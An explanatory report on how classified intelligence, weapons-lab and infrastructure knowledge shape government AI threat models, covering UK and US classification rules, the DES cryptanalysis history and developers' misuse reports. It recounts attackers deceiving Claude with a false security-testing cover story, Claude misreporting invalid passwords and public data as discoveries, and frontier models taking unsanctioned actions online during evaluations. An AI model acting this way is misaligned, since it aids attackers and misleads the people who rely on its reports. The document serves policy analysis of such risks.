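# Classified and national-security knowledge in government AI threat models

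## Threat models, classification and the bodies involved

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models, chiefly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The United Kingdom opened one in November 2023, and the United States also has one. The companies that train the models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ("developers" from here on), run many of the same tests. Unlike developers, the institutes can consult intelligence agencies, defence laboratories and nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff know things that governments keep from the public.

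What can a government institute know about AI-enabled harm that a developer cannot, and who can check it? The second question matters as much as the first because officials may conclude from secret evidence that a model is too dangerous to release, and neither the developer nor an outside scientist could then examine their reasons.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a stated account of who might cause a harm, with what means, by which steps, and where AI would help. A full one has seven parts:

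- the adversary, meaning the state, group or person whom the model supposes to be attempting the harm
- the motive
- the means: money, people, skills, equipment
- the steps of the attempt
- the hardest step, where most such attempts would fail
- the harm that would follow success
- the point at which AI helps, and by how much

Specialists call the increase in an adversary's chance of success that comes from using an AI model "uplift".

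The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the UK institute develops threat models with its partners. For cyberattacks, the institute and its security partners identify scenarios that could cause significant harm, define the capabilities a model would need for each scenario to work, and try to establish how expert a person must be to get that help from the model. The institute plans to study which capabilities are the bottlenecks. For crime, it writes threat models with the Home Office, police and national security partners, and counts only help beyond what a criminal could already find on the internet or the dark web.

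A capability test is narrower because it measures what a model can do without specifying who is using it. When the institute published its agenda, it had more than 80 automated cyber tests, the hardest of which require roughly the skills of a cybersecurity expert. A high score shows that the model can do those tasks, but not whether any would-be attacker lacks those particular skills.

Automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so the institute also has cyber experts prompt the models by hand, which better imitates a sophisticated attacker. It also plans studies in which less skilled people attempt cyber tasks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Both methods require a threat model to determine which attacker to imitate.

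### An invented attack on a water utility

Suppose a group of a dozen people wants to cut off a town's water for several days by attacking the utility's computers. They must get into the office network, cross from there to the separate network that runs the pumps, stop the pumps in a way that operators cannot quickly undo, and stay unnoticed long enough to do it. Give these steps invented chances of success of 50%, 40%, 5% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have worked. The chance of the whole attempt is their product:

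0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200.

An AI model that made the first step certain would double the group's chance of success, to one in 100. A second model might be no help in breaking into networks but raise the chance of completing the third step from 5% to 25%, which would make the group's overall chance one in 40. A capability test on network intrusion would rank the first model higher, even though the second would help the group more.

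If the group has instead recruited a former plant engineer, its chance at the third step is already 50%, and without AI it would succeed one time in 20. The model that is good at intrusion now raises that to one in ten, while the other model adds nothing. Which model is dangerous therefore depends on who belongs to the group, so it can't be determined by testing the models alone.

Some parts of this threat model are easy to fill in from a library. Others are not:

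| Part | In the invented case | What public sources offer | What only secret sources could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A group of a dozen | Court records, the group's own statements, security firms' reports | Members' identities, from informants or intercepted messages |
| Motive | To cut off a town's water | Manifestos and past targets | Private talk that separates a plan from a boast |
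| Means | Two good hackers, little money | Skills shown in earlier attacks | A new recruit, a purchase, quiet help from a state |
| Steps | Four, from office network to pumps | Incident reports, research papers | Attempts that agencies stopped without announcing it |
| Hardest step | Stopping the pumps for days | Engineers' general judgement | Results of tests on the utility's real systems |
| Harm | Several days without water | Records of past outages | Undisclosed weaknesses, or a military site on the same supply |
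| Where AI helps | The third step | Tests on any released model | Evidence that this group already uses a model, and for what |

Public sources provide much of the information a threat model needs about the steps of an attack and the harm it would cause. Classified sources matter most for describing the adversary's identity, motive and means. Identifying the hardest step takes both, because an engineer can say what is difficult in general but needs intelligence about a particular group to judge what would be difficult for its members.

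Some useful evidence is neither public nor classified, such as developers' records of what people have asked their models. The AI Security Institute plans to analyse such data with developers and police. Secrecy does not make a source reliable, since informants can lie and analysts can misread intercepted messages.

### Who may read a secret in the United States

Most American secrets fall under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which federal regulations still cited in July 2026. Under the order, an authorised official may classify information if the government owns or controls it or it was produced by or for the government, if its subject falls into one of eight categories, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The level depends on the expected damage to national security: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and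 Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

The categories include intelligence sources and methods, infrastructure vulnerabilities, and the development or use of weapons of mass destruction, so they cover most of what a serious threat model would contain. An informant's report on the water group would easily qualify. The order would not ordinarily cover a developer's private test results, because the government neither owns nor controls them.

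A person needs three things to read classified information: a clearance (official permission, given after vetting), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. A need to know means the executive branch has determined that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in a government task. An AI scientist with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot read Top Secret documents unrelated to such a task. For information under exceptional threat, senior officials can also set up a "special access program", which has a small number of readers and stricter rules than the information's classification level would normally require. One agency may share classified information with another without asking the agency that produced it, unless the producer has marked the document to forbid this.

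Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standards for secrecy and that no single item reveals. The make of a utility's pumps, the name of its maintenance contractor and the date of its next shutdown might each be public, but a table of all three for every utility in a region could still be Secret. An AI test could be classified for the same reason, since a thousand questions taken from textbooks might together show which step of an attack officials consider the hardest.

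The order has some safeguards against overclassification. Officials may not classify information to hide a breach of the law or prevent embarrassment, and they should not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to. Where only a small part of a document is secret, they should, whenever practical, move that part into an addendum or prepare a version that more people can read. People who already have access may challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of senior officials. Outsiders can request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to the same panel. Both processes decide whether information should stay secret, not whether it is correct.

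Classification normally lasts ten years unless an official can set an earlier date, and it can last 25. A threat model written for a 2026 AI system could stay classified until 2036, when the system will probably no longer be in use.

### The British levels

The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) has three tiers: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. These do not correspond exactly to the American tiers. OFFICIAL covers most of what the public sector produces, including material already cleared for publication, and people need no national security vetting to read it. The UK also had a CONFIDENTIAL level until a 2014 reform cut six levels to three, according to Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?*.

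Officials choose a classification tier based on the likely damage if the information were compromised and on who would try to steal it. SECRET is for material whose loss could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security, and its protections should withstand capable, determined attackers. Officials assume that advanced hostile states will spend years and large sums trying to get TOP SECRET material. Regular access to SECRET material requires Security Check vetting, and regular access to TOP SECRET material requires the deeper Developed Vetting.

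The need-to-know principle applies here as well, although the Cabinet Office pairs it with a "need to share" where wider circulation would be useful. Codewords give extra protection to particular assets or events. National markings such as UK EYES ONLY restrict readers by nationality, whatever their clearance, so a foreign scientist working in a British institute could not see a paper marked this way without its creator's consent. Under the policy, large collections of OFFICIAL data "may warrant additional controls", which is a milder version of the American compilation rule.

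The scheme is administrative and has no statute of its own. The criminal offences come from the Official Secrets Act 1989. A reader may argue that a marking is wrong, but only the creator of the information, in the organisation that produced it, can change the marking. Officials cannot refuse a freedom of information request because of a marking alone; they must weigh each request on its merits.

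### Why nuclear information is different

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear weapons information in the United States, and the 2009 order does not change it. The act creates a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has since declassified.

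The National Academies' *A Description of the Current System*, written by a committee in the mid-1990s, explains that the Department of Energy treats Restricted Data as "born classified". On that reading, the information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has seen it and the government played no part in producing it. Other secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them.

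The current regulations, published as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, are somewhat milder than the phrase suggests. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the Energy Department's classification director decides whether to classify it. The director considers, among other things, whether release would help terrorists or another state build a weapon, and whether the information is already so widely known that secrecy would look absurd. If there is significant doubt, the director may not classify the information. The director presumes that basic science is unclassified and that detailed weapon designs are classified.

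If a person or company generates nuclear information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary may classify it, in writing and with a public notice that need not give any details. The 2009 order provides no such power. This matters for AI because the definition of Restricted Data does not exclude text written by a company's model. Such text could qualify even if it drew entirely on public sources, because the nuclear rules, like the order, allow unclassified facts to become classified in combination.

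The eCFR also has a "no comment" rule, which forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether suspected Restricted Data in the open literature is accurate, because confirmation can do more damage than the original publication. If officials applied the same reasoning to a chatbot's answers, a weapons scientist could not tell the developer which answers were right. Restricted Data has no expiry date, so documents that contain it stay classified until an authorised official acts. Any member of the public may propose that the department declassify information, but the proposal must describe that information, which the public is not supposed to have.

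### The bodies

The **UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)**, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release. It lists the National Cyber Security Centre and Dstl among its partners. It says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Its published agenda omits the details of its research on dual-use science, which concerns the misuse of models that are highly capable at scientific tasks.

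**GCHQ**, the British signals intelligence agency, intercepts communications and protects the government's own. The **National Cyber Security Centre** (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that advises companies and the public on cyberattacks.

**Dstl**, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, belongs to the Ministry of Defence. Its chemical and biological scientists work at Porton Down in Wiltshire.

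**CAISI** is the American testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The centre chairs that taskforce, which is called TRAINS. By October 2026 the centre's name, and the title of its NIST web page, was *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI). The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The text below uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for all periods. The centre is charged with leading "unclassified evaluations"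 of national security risks. For evaluation work more broadly, it coordinates with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

The **National Security Agency (NSA)** is GCHQ's American counterpart and is part of the Department of Defense. It has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, and a White House order of June 2026 gives the NSA's director a role in a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.

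The National Nuclear Security Administration (**NNSA**) is the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. It oversees the three **national laboratories** whose core work is on weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Most of the department's other national laboratories are civilian. CAISI cannot decide whether new nuclear information is Restricted Data, because under the eCFR only the Department of Energy can make that first decision.

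## What governments know that developers do not

Governments have four kinds of knowledge that can change a threat model and that developers mostly lack. Intelligence agencies learn what adversaries want and what they can do. Defence and weapons laboratories know why earlier weapons programmes worked or failed. Signals agencies know of unpublished software flaws and code-breaking methods. The officials who protect a country's infrastructure know how weak its defences are.

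### Adversaries' intentions and abilities

Governments mainly learn from intelligence who the adversary is, what its motive is and what means it has. They occasionally publish some of this intelligence. In February 2022 Defence Intelligence, a branch of Britain's Ministry of Defence, posted President Putin's invasion plan on Twitter the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine. Anyone could buy satellite pictures of the troops near the border, but the pictures could not show whether he meant to attack or was bluffing.

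A detailed British example for AI is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. It combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It covers break-ins to computer systems but not other threats such as influence operations.

British intelligence analysts express likelihood in fixed phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities. The government set out the scale in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The right-hand column below gives judgements that the NCSC's analysts made with each phrase:

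| Phrase | Probability | What the NCSC expected by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | (no judgement) |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish |
| Realistic possibility | About 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay as they are |
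| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Technical surprise |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | AI tools give more states and groups the ability to break into systems |
| Almost certain | About 95–100% | AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense |

The analysts also thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. In the near term, only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to benefit fully from AI in advanced operations. Most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

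Readers can easily misjudge these phrases. "Unlikely" means roughly a one in four to one in three chance, which is far too high to leave out of a threat model. Dhami (2018) found that analysts also use a wide variety of expressions for uncertainty, and may use some of the standard ones differently from how their organisations recommend.

Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement separately from its probability. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* describes how they choose high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst can think something highly likely on thin evidence, so the rating serves as a warning to readers. The *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, which apply across British intelligence assessment, say analysts should make the quality of their information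 explicit. The published NCSC assessment uses the probability phrases but has no confidence ratings.

Readers also cannot see the evidence. The NCSC analysts wrote that attackers are almost certainly already using AI to study victims, find flaws, trick people into granting access, write basic malware and process stolen data. They named no group, described no incident and did not mark which judgements rest on secret intelligence. Their claim about highly capable states could come from an intercepted account of some country's programme, or from general reasoning about money, data and skilled staff that a developer could also have done.

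Digital Watch's *UK NCSC* reports a more specific judgement from January 2024, when NCSC analysts saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states hold collections of malware large enough to train AI models. On the official scale, a realistic possibility is slightly less likely than not. A developer could not learn about such collections from its own records, because a state that trains its own model need not be a customer. If the judgement is right, safeguards on commercial models would do little to stop those states.

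### Why past weapons programmes failed

A laboratory that has built weapons or studied other people's attempts may know which step stopped those attempts. This knowledge changes which step counts as the hardest in a threat model, and therefore the estimate of uplift.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, a well-documented public case, had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo building, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Two years later they killed more than a dozen people on the city's subway with the nerve agent sarin. A threat model that treated scientific training and money as the main obstacles would have predicted more success in 1993 than the cult had.

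Defence laboratories can add cases that never became public and test which obstacles are real. Scientists at Porton Down worked on chemical and biological weapons before Britain gave them up, and the NNSA's laboratories still maintain the American nuclear arsenal.

A recent case shows where such knowledge would help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours returned to ask Claude why the test had failed.

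Anthropic could see the software work but had a limited view of the rest of the programme. How much Claude improved the group's chance of success depends on what usually stops such programmes. The improvement could be large if most fail because they can't write guidance software, but is probably small if most fail because of poor manufacturing or a shortage of parts. Someone who had examined many earlier attempts could say which cause is more common. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically uncovered this kind of work, using recovered hardware and public sources.

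The history of past programmes can also mislead, partly because laboratories can only study the programmes that somebody discovered. A programme that failed because it could not recruit specialists might also succeed now if a model can do their work, whereas one that failed because it lacked a material would probably still fail.

### Undisclosed flaws and code-breaking methods

Secret technical knowledge can change the steps of a threat model by revealing a route that outsiders do not know exists. One example is a zero-day, a software flaw that has no available fix and that the software's maker probably does not know about. An agency that has found one knows a way into a system that a public threat model would treat as secure.

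The best-documented case is the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, invited designs for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. Few people replied, so it asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a design. The bureau had turned to the NSA for help because the agency had a near-monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise, as the NSA official Dickie George recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). The bureau adopted IBM's design as DES in 1977.

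DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key. Each block goes through 16 rounds, and in every round some of its bits pass through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. Each S-box turns six bits into four. Without the S-boxes, the cipher would be trivial to break. The government published the whole algorithm, including these tables, but not the reasons for choosing them.

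One reason was a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained it and revealed the design rules. He had helped to design the cipher at IBM. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way.
2. Before message bits enter an S-box, the cipher combines them with key bits by XOR, a form of addition without carrying. Both messages meet the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The attacker therefore knows the difference going into the S-box in the first round without knowing the key.
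3. S-boxes turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would suggest. For one S-box and one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference.
4. The attacker links likely differences from round to round. If the two encrypted messages end up with the predicted difference, they reveal something about the key.

The chance that the whole chain works is roughly the product of the chances at each S-box where the two messages differ, just as the chance of the attack on the water utility was the product of the chances of its steps. IBM's team limited each of these chances to at most 1/4 by choosing S-boxes in which no more than 8 of the 32 pairs share an output difference. They also arranged the wiring so that the messages would differ at an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. An attacker has to predict about 12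 of the 16 rounds, which gives around 19 factors, and (1/4)¹⁹ is about one in 275 billion.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later developed the attack independently and published it in a series of papers and a book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, calling it a new type of attack. They estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. The attacker would have to get a machine holding the secret key to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of data, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

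IBM's team knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Nothing comparable appeared in the open literature until the late 1980s, and the method itself did not appear there until 1990. After discussions with the NSA, the designers decided to keep their design reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the method. It worked against many ciphers, so revealing it would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries.

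Outsiders saw unexplained tables and knew that a spy agency had been involved. Many suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. At one workshop, according to a record in NIST's archive, some participants questioned whether a standard based on classified criteria was acceptable, and others pointed out that the defence department and the Atomic Energy Commission already had such standards. A workshop in September 1977 concluded that DES was sound, but participants complained that they could not assess it fully while IBM withheld its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it to keep private some of what it had learned from the testing.

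The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then investigated the allegations. Its staff wrote a classified study, and in April 1978 the committee released a four-page public summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*. According to the summary, IBM had invented the cipher and made all the important decisions, while the NSA had helped indirectly with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design in any way. Sceptics who already distrusted the government's secret reasons could not check these findings against the study, because it was classified too.

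In 2011 George gave an account that is hard to reconcile with this. "We had to change the S-boxes," he told a security conference, so that they would withstand practical attacks. He also said he had found conflicting notes from different NSA teams. So it remains unclear how much of the strengthening was IBM's work and how much was the NSA's. But once the method was public, any cryptographer could check that the S-boxes resisted it without relying on either account.

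The sceptics had a better case about the key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and one scientist argued at a workshop in 1976 that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day. The short key did prove to be a weakness of DES, and outsiders could work this out without secret information. They had also suspected a problem in the part they could not examine, but they were wrong about that.

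A public threat model written in 1980 for another cipher would have left out differential cryptanalysis, though IBM and the NSA knew of it. Similarly, if an AI model rediscovered a method that only agencies knew, a tester without access to that knowledge might not realise that an agency already considered the method dangerous.

The government's lead did not last. George said that DES gave outside researchers a problem to work on, which ended the NSA's monopoly. The agency also gained from seeing what those researchers found. IBM's scientists knew the secret too.

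### The state of a country's own defences

The damage an attack does depends on the condition of its target, which the target's owner and government usually know better than any AI developer. This knowledge changes the estimate of harm in a threat model, and often which step of the attack appears hardest.

The NCSC hears about attacks that victims never publicise. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with flaws in internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. A model that is very good at finding new flaws gives attackers less help than its test scores would lead one to expect if they can log in with a stolen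 password.

In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the agency also used frontier AI models to search the government's own code for vulnerabilities and found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Officials presumably know which systems have these issues and how many of the issues are real. Those details are much more useful for a threat model than the public total because they help show what an attacker with a similar model and the same code could find.

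Officials also keep lists of possible disasters. A document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains how they choose which ones to include in the National Security Risk Assessment. Departments first compile comprehensive registers of risks. To pass the likelihood test, a risk must be a credible possibility within two years, and evidence of a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year is generally enough. The registers can therefore include events that an outsider would dismiss as too improbable to model.

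This knowledge also has gaps. Private companies own much of the infrastructure in both countries, and the NCSC's count of reports leaves out attacks that victims did not notice or chose not to report.

### How secret knowledge changes an estimate

Invented numbers show how much difference this knowledge can make. Suppose that 20 groups are trying to carry out some attack, and that an AI model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of extra successes is the number of groups multiplied by the rise in the chance:

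20 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.4

Now suppose that intelligence finds only two such groups, or that there are 20 but a weapons laboratory reports that the model does not help with their hardest step:

| What is known | Groups | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimate | 20 | 1% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Intelligence finds only two groups | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.04 |
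| AI does not help with the hardest step | 20 | 1% | 1.2% | 0.04 |

Either discovery cuts the estimate to a tenth, though the model's capability test scores could be the same in all three cases. Secret knowledge can also raise an estimate. If intelligence agencies found 60 groups, the estimate would be 1.2.

The two cases that give 0.04 call for different responses. If only two groups are trying, the police can watch them, and the danger grows if more groups form. If 20 groups are trying and the hardest step is stopping them, officials should retest each new model on that step, because a model that helped with it could raise the figure back to 0.4.

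Officials who have found two groups may also have missed some. Suppose they see a 10% chance that they have missed the other 18. The expected number of groups is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8, and the expected number of extra successes is 3.8 × 0.02 = 0.076, nearly double the estimate of 0.04 that assumes there are only two groups. A developer who received only the 0.04 figure could not tell whether officials had allowed for missed groups.

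### How much of the advantage is real

Many attackers do not need secrets. Most successful cyberattacks still use known flaws, weak passwords and deception, according to techUK's account of the NCSC's 2026 review. The group in Yemen adapted an open-source autopilot and the kind of computer found in phones. Anthropic also found a user in China, apparently a defence intelligence writer, using Claude to compile briefings for senior officials on foreign microwave weapons. The material came from public sources, and one report was 23 pages long.

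Classified information can be wrong, even where it adds something, such as knowledge of which published methods work in practice. Intelligence agencies have badly misjudged foreign weapons programmes, and secrecy makes such errors harder for outsiders to catch.

### What developers know that governments do not

Developers can read what people ask their models to do. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

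The logs showed that the group's members told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. The logs also showed that Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

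An agency investigating a victim's network might have noticed an unusually fast intruder. It would have had much more trouble discovering the cover story, the made-up passwords or the few minutes of human attention. These details show where AI helped the group and where it fell short.

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 also provides a check on the NCSC's assessment, which was six months old when the report was published. The NCSC had judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. GTG-1002 did not contradict this, because people still made the main decisions. But they spent only a few minutes approving hours of machine work, which is closer to full automation than many readers of the assessment would have expected.

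By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working. That fits poorly with the NCSC's view that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in the near term. In August 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned about frontier models that had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during evaluations. The 2025 assessment concentrated on human attackers and did not discuss this possibility, although it did describe technical surprise as likely.

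Developers can also count cases of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

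These figures may not represent all misuse, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Even so, the data show which steps attackers want help with. An agency without access to the logs would have to infer this from the attacks it happened to discover.

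A developer cannot see what people do after they stop using its model. Anthropic describes a researcher linked to Chinese military institutions who used Claude to write air-defence targeting software while running a second model on a private network. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that it could use offline. Anthropic cannot know what the researcher or the group did next.

Developers also have difficulty establishing who is using their models. Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its evidence, so readers have to take the attribution on trust, much as they do the NCSC's claims. In another case, a small Russian team used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones and claimed to be funded by Russia's Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could see the team's code and test hardware but could not verify who was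 paying them, which an intelligence agency might be able to do.

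## How the knowledge reaches the AI institutes

Need-to-know rules exist to stop secrets from travelling, so an AI institute cannot simply ask an intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory for its files. In practice, institutes have four ways to benefit from what those bodies know:

- hiring or borrowing people who already have clearances and relevant experience
- joining a taskforce with the agencies that hold the secrets
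- having models tested on classified computer networks
- asking laboratories to run experiments

Hired specialists bring the knowledge with them, but for a test on a classified network, the AI model is moved to the network and the secrets stay there.

### Hiring cleared specialists

Suppose a former intelligence analyst joins an institute that is testing whether AI models could help a group cut off a town's water. She knows from classified reports that the group has good hackers but is struggling with the pumps. Most of the institute's test questions are about breaking into office networks, so she suggests writing more about pump controls. This improves the test without her colleagues having to read the classified reports.

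When a cleared official moves to an AI institute and suggests something based on classified reports, she can't tell uncleared colleagues why, so they can't tell if the reports are wrong. They may also guess the reason, which reveals some of what she must protect. Her knowledge will go out of date unless someone in government decides that she needs new reports for her new job.

The UK institute has recruited its roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director at the time, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ.

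The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026) gives an idea of how much secret material its staff may handle. It is for a role studying what specialised biological models could enable. The successful applicant must pass Security Check vetting and then Developed Vetting, the level for TOP SECRET material. Experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence is an advantage, as is experience at universities, public health bodies or biotech companies. The chemical and biological team expects to work more closely with the security services over the following year than ever before.

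Developed Vetting normally requires about ten years' residence in the UK. A biologist who moved to London in 2020 would usually have to wait until 2030, by which time the models in question will have been replaced. The institute's application form asks whether candidates are citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The institute does not explain why it asks.

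Most jobs at the institute require only a basic check and a criminal records check, though it strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. It states any higher requirement in the advertisement. A virologist with Developed Vetting may therefore work near a machine-learning engineer who can't read the documents a test is based on. The institute also takes people on secondment from other employers, but the advertisement does not name those employers.

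### What is on record about the British partnerships

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would now concentrate on risks with security implications and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out the renamed institute's partnerships. The institute would assess the risks of frontier AI with Dstl, work with the national security community and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), and build on the NCSC's expertise. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

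Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community. But Kyle said the institute's work would not change, so some of these relationships probably already existed.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) was more specific about Dstl in *Letter AI Security Institute*. He told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI. He did not tell her how many people were involved, what they exchanged or whether any of it was secret.

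It is easy to read more into these statements than they contain:

| Body | What is on record | What would be inference |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, helps to identify cyber scenarios; the interim director came from GCHQ | That institute staff read GCHQ's secret reports on particular attackers |
| Ministry of Defence | Its laboratory, Dstl, works with the institute | That military planners influence which risks the institute studies |
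| Dstl | Joint assessment of dual-use scientific capabilities | That Dstl supplies records of past weapons programmes |
| Porton Down | It is where Dstl does its chemical and biological work | That its scientists test AI models or write the institute's questions |

Neither the press release nor Kyle's letter mentions Porton Down, but the inference about the site is reasonable, since Dstl would probably consult its own chemists and biologists about chemical and biological misuse. Even so, a Dstl scientist could advise the institute from published papers alone, without sharing any classified information.

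The stated purpose of the Dstl partnership is to assess what frontier AI models can do and the risks they pose. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) instead treated the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. That may describe the government's wider policy rather than this partnership.

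In one published example, the AI Security Institute worked with government partners on a set of requests for technical help with crime, some openly harmful and others with possible innocent uses. The institute reworded the requests to make a much larger set, gave them to various models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Its sample request, about how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing, requires no secret knowledge to write. The grades measure only how readily a model complies, so a model that complies every time might still give a criminal nothing useful.

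The institute may well have better examples that it can't show. It does not publish all its methods, and The New York Times reports that it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a partnership altered a few test questions or overturned the institute's view of a model.

### TRAINS, the American taskforce

In a taskforce, specialists stay in their own agencies, with their own files and networks, and contribute advice, equipment and time. The AI institute gets comments on its tests and people to help run them, without having to arrange a new job or clearance for each specialist.

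NIST announced the TRAINS taskforce on 20 November 2024, with what is now CAISI in the chair. The founding members, as listed by NIST, were:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River
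- the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research

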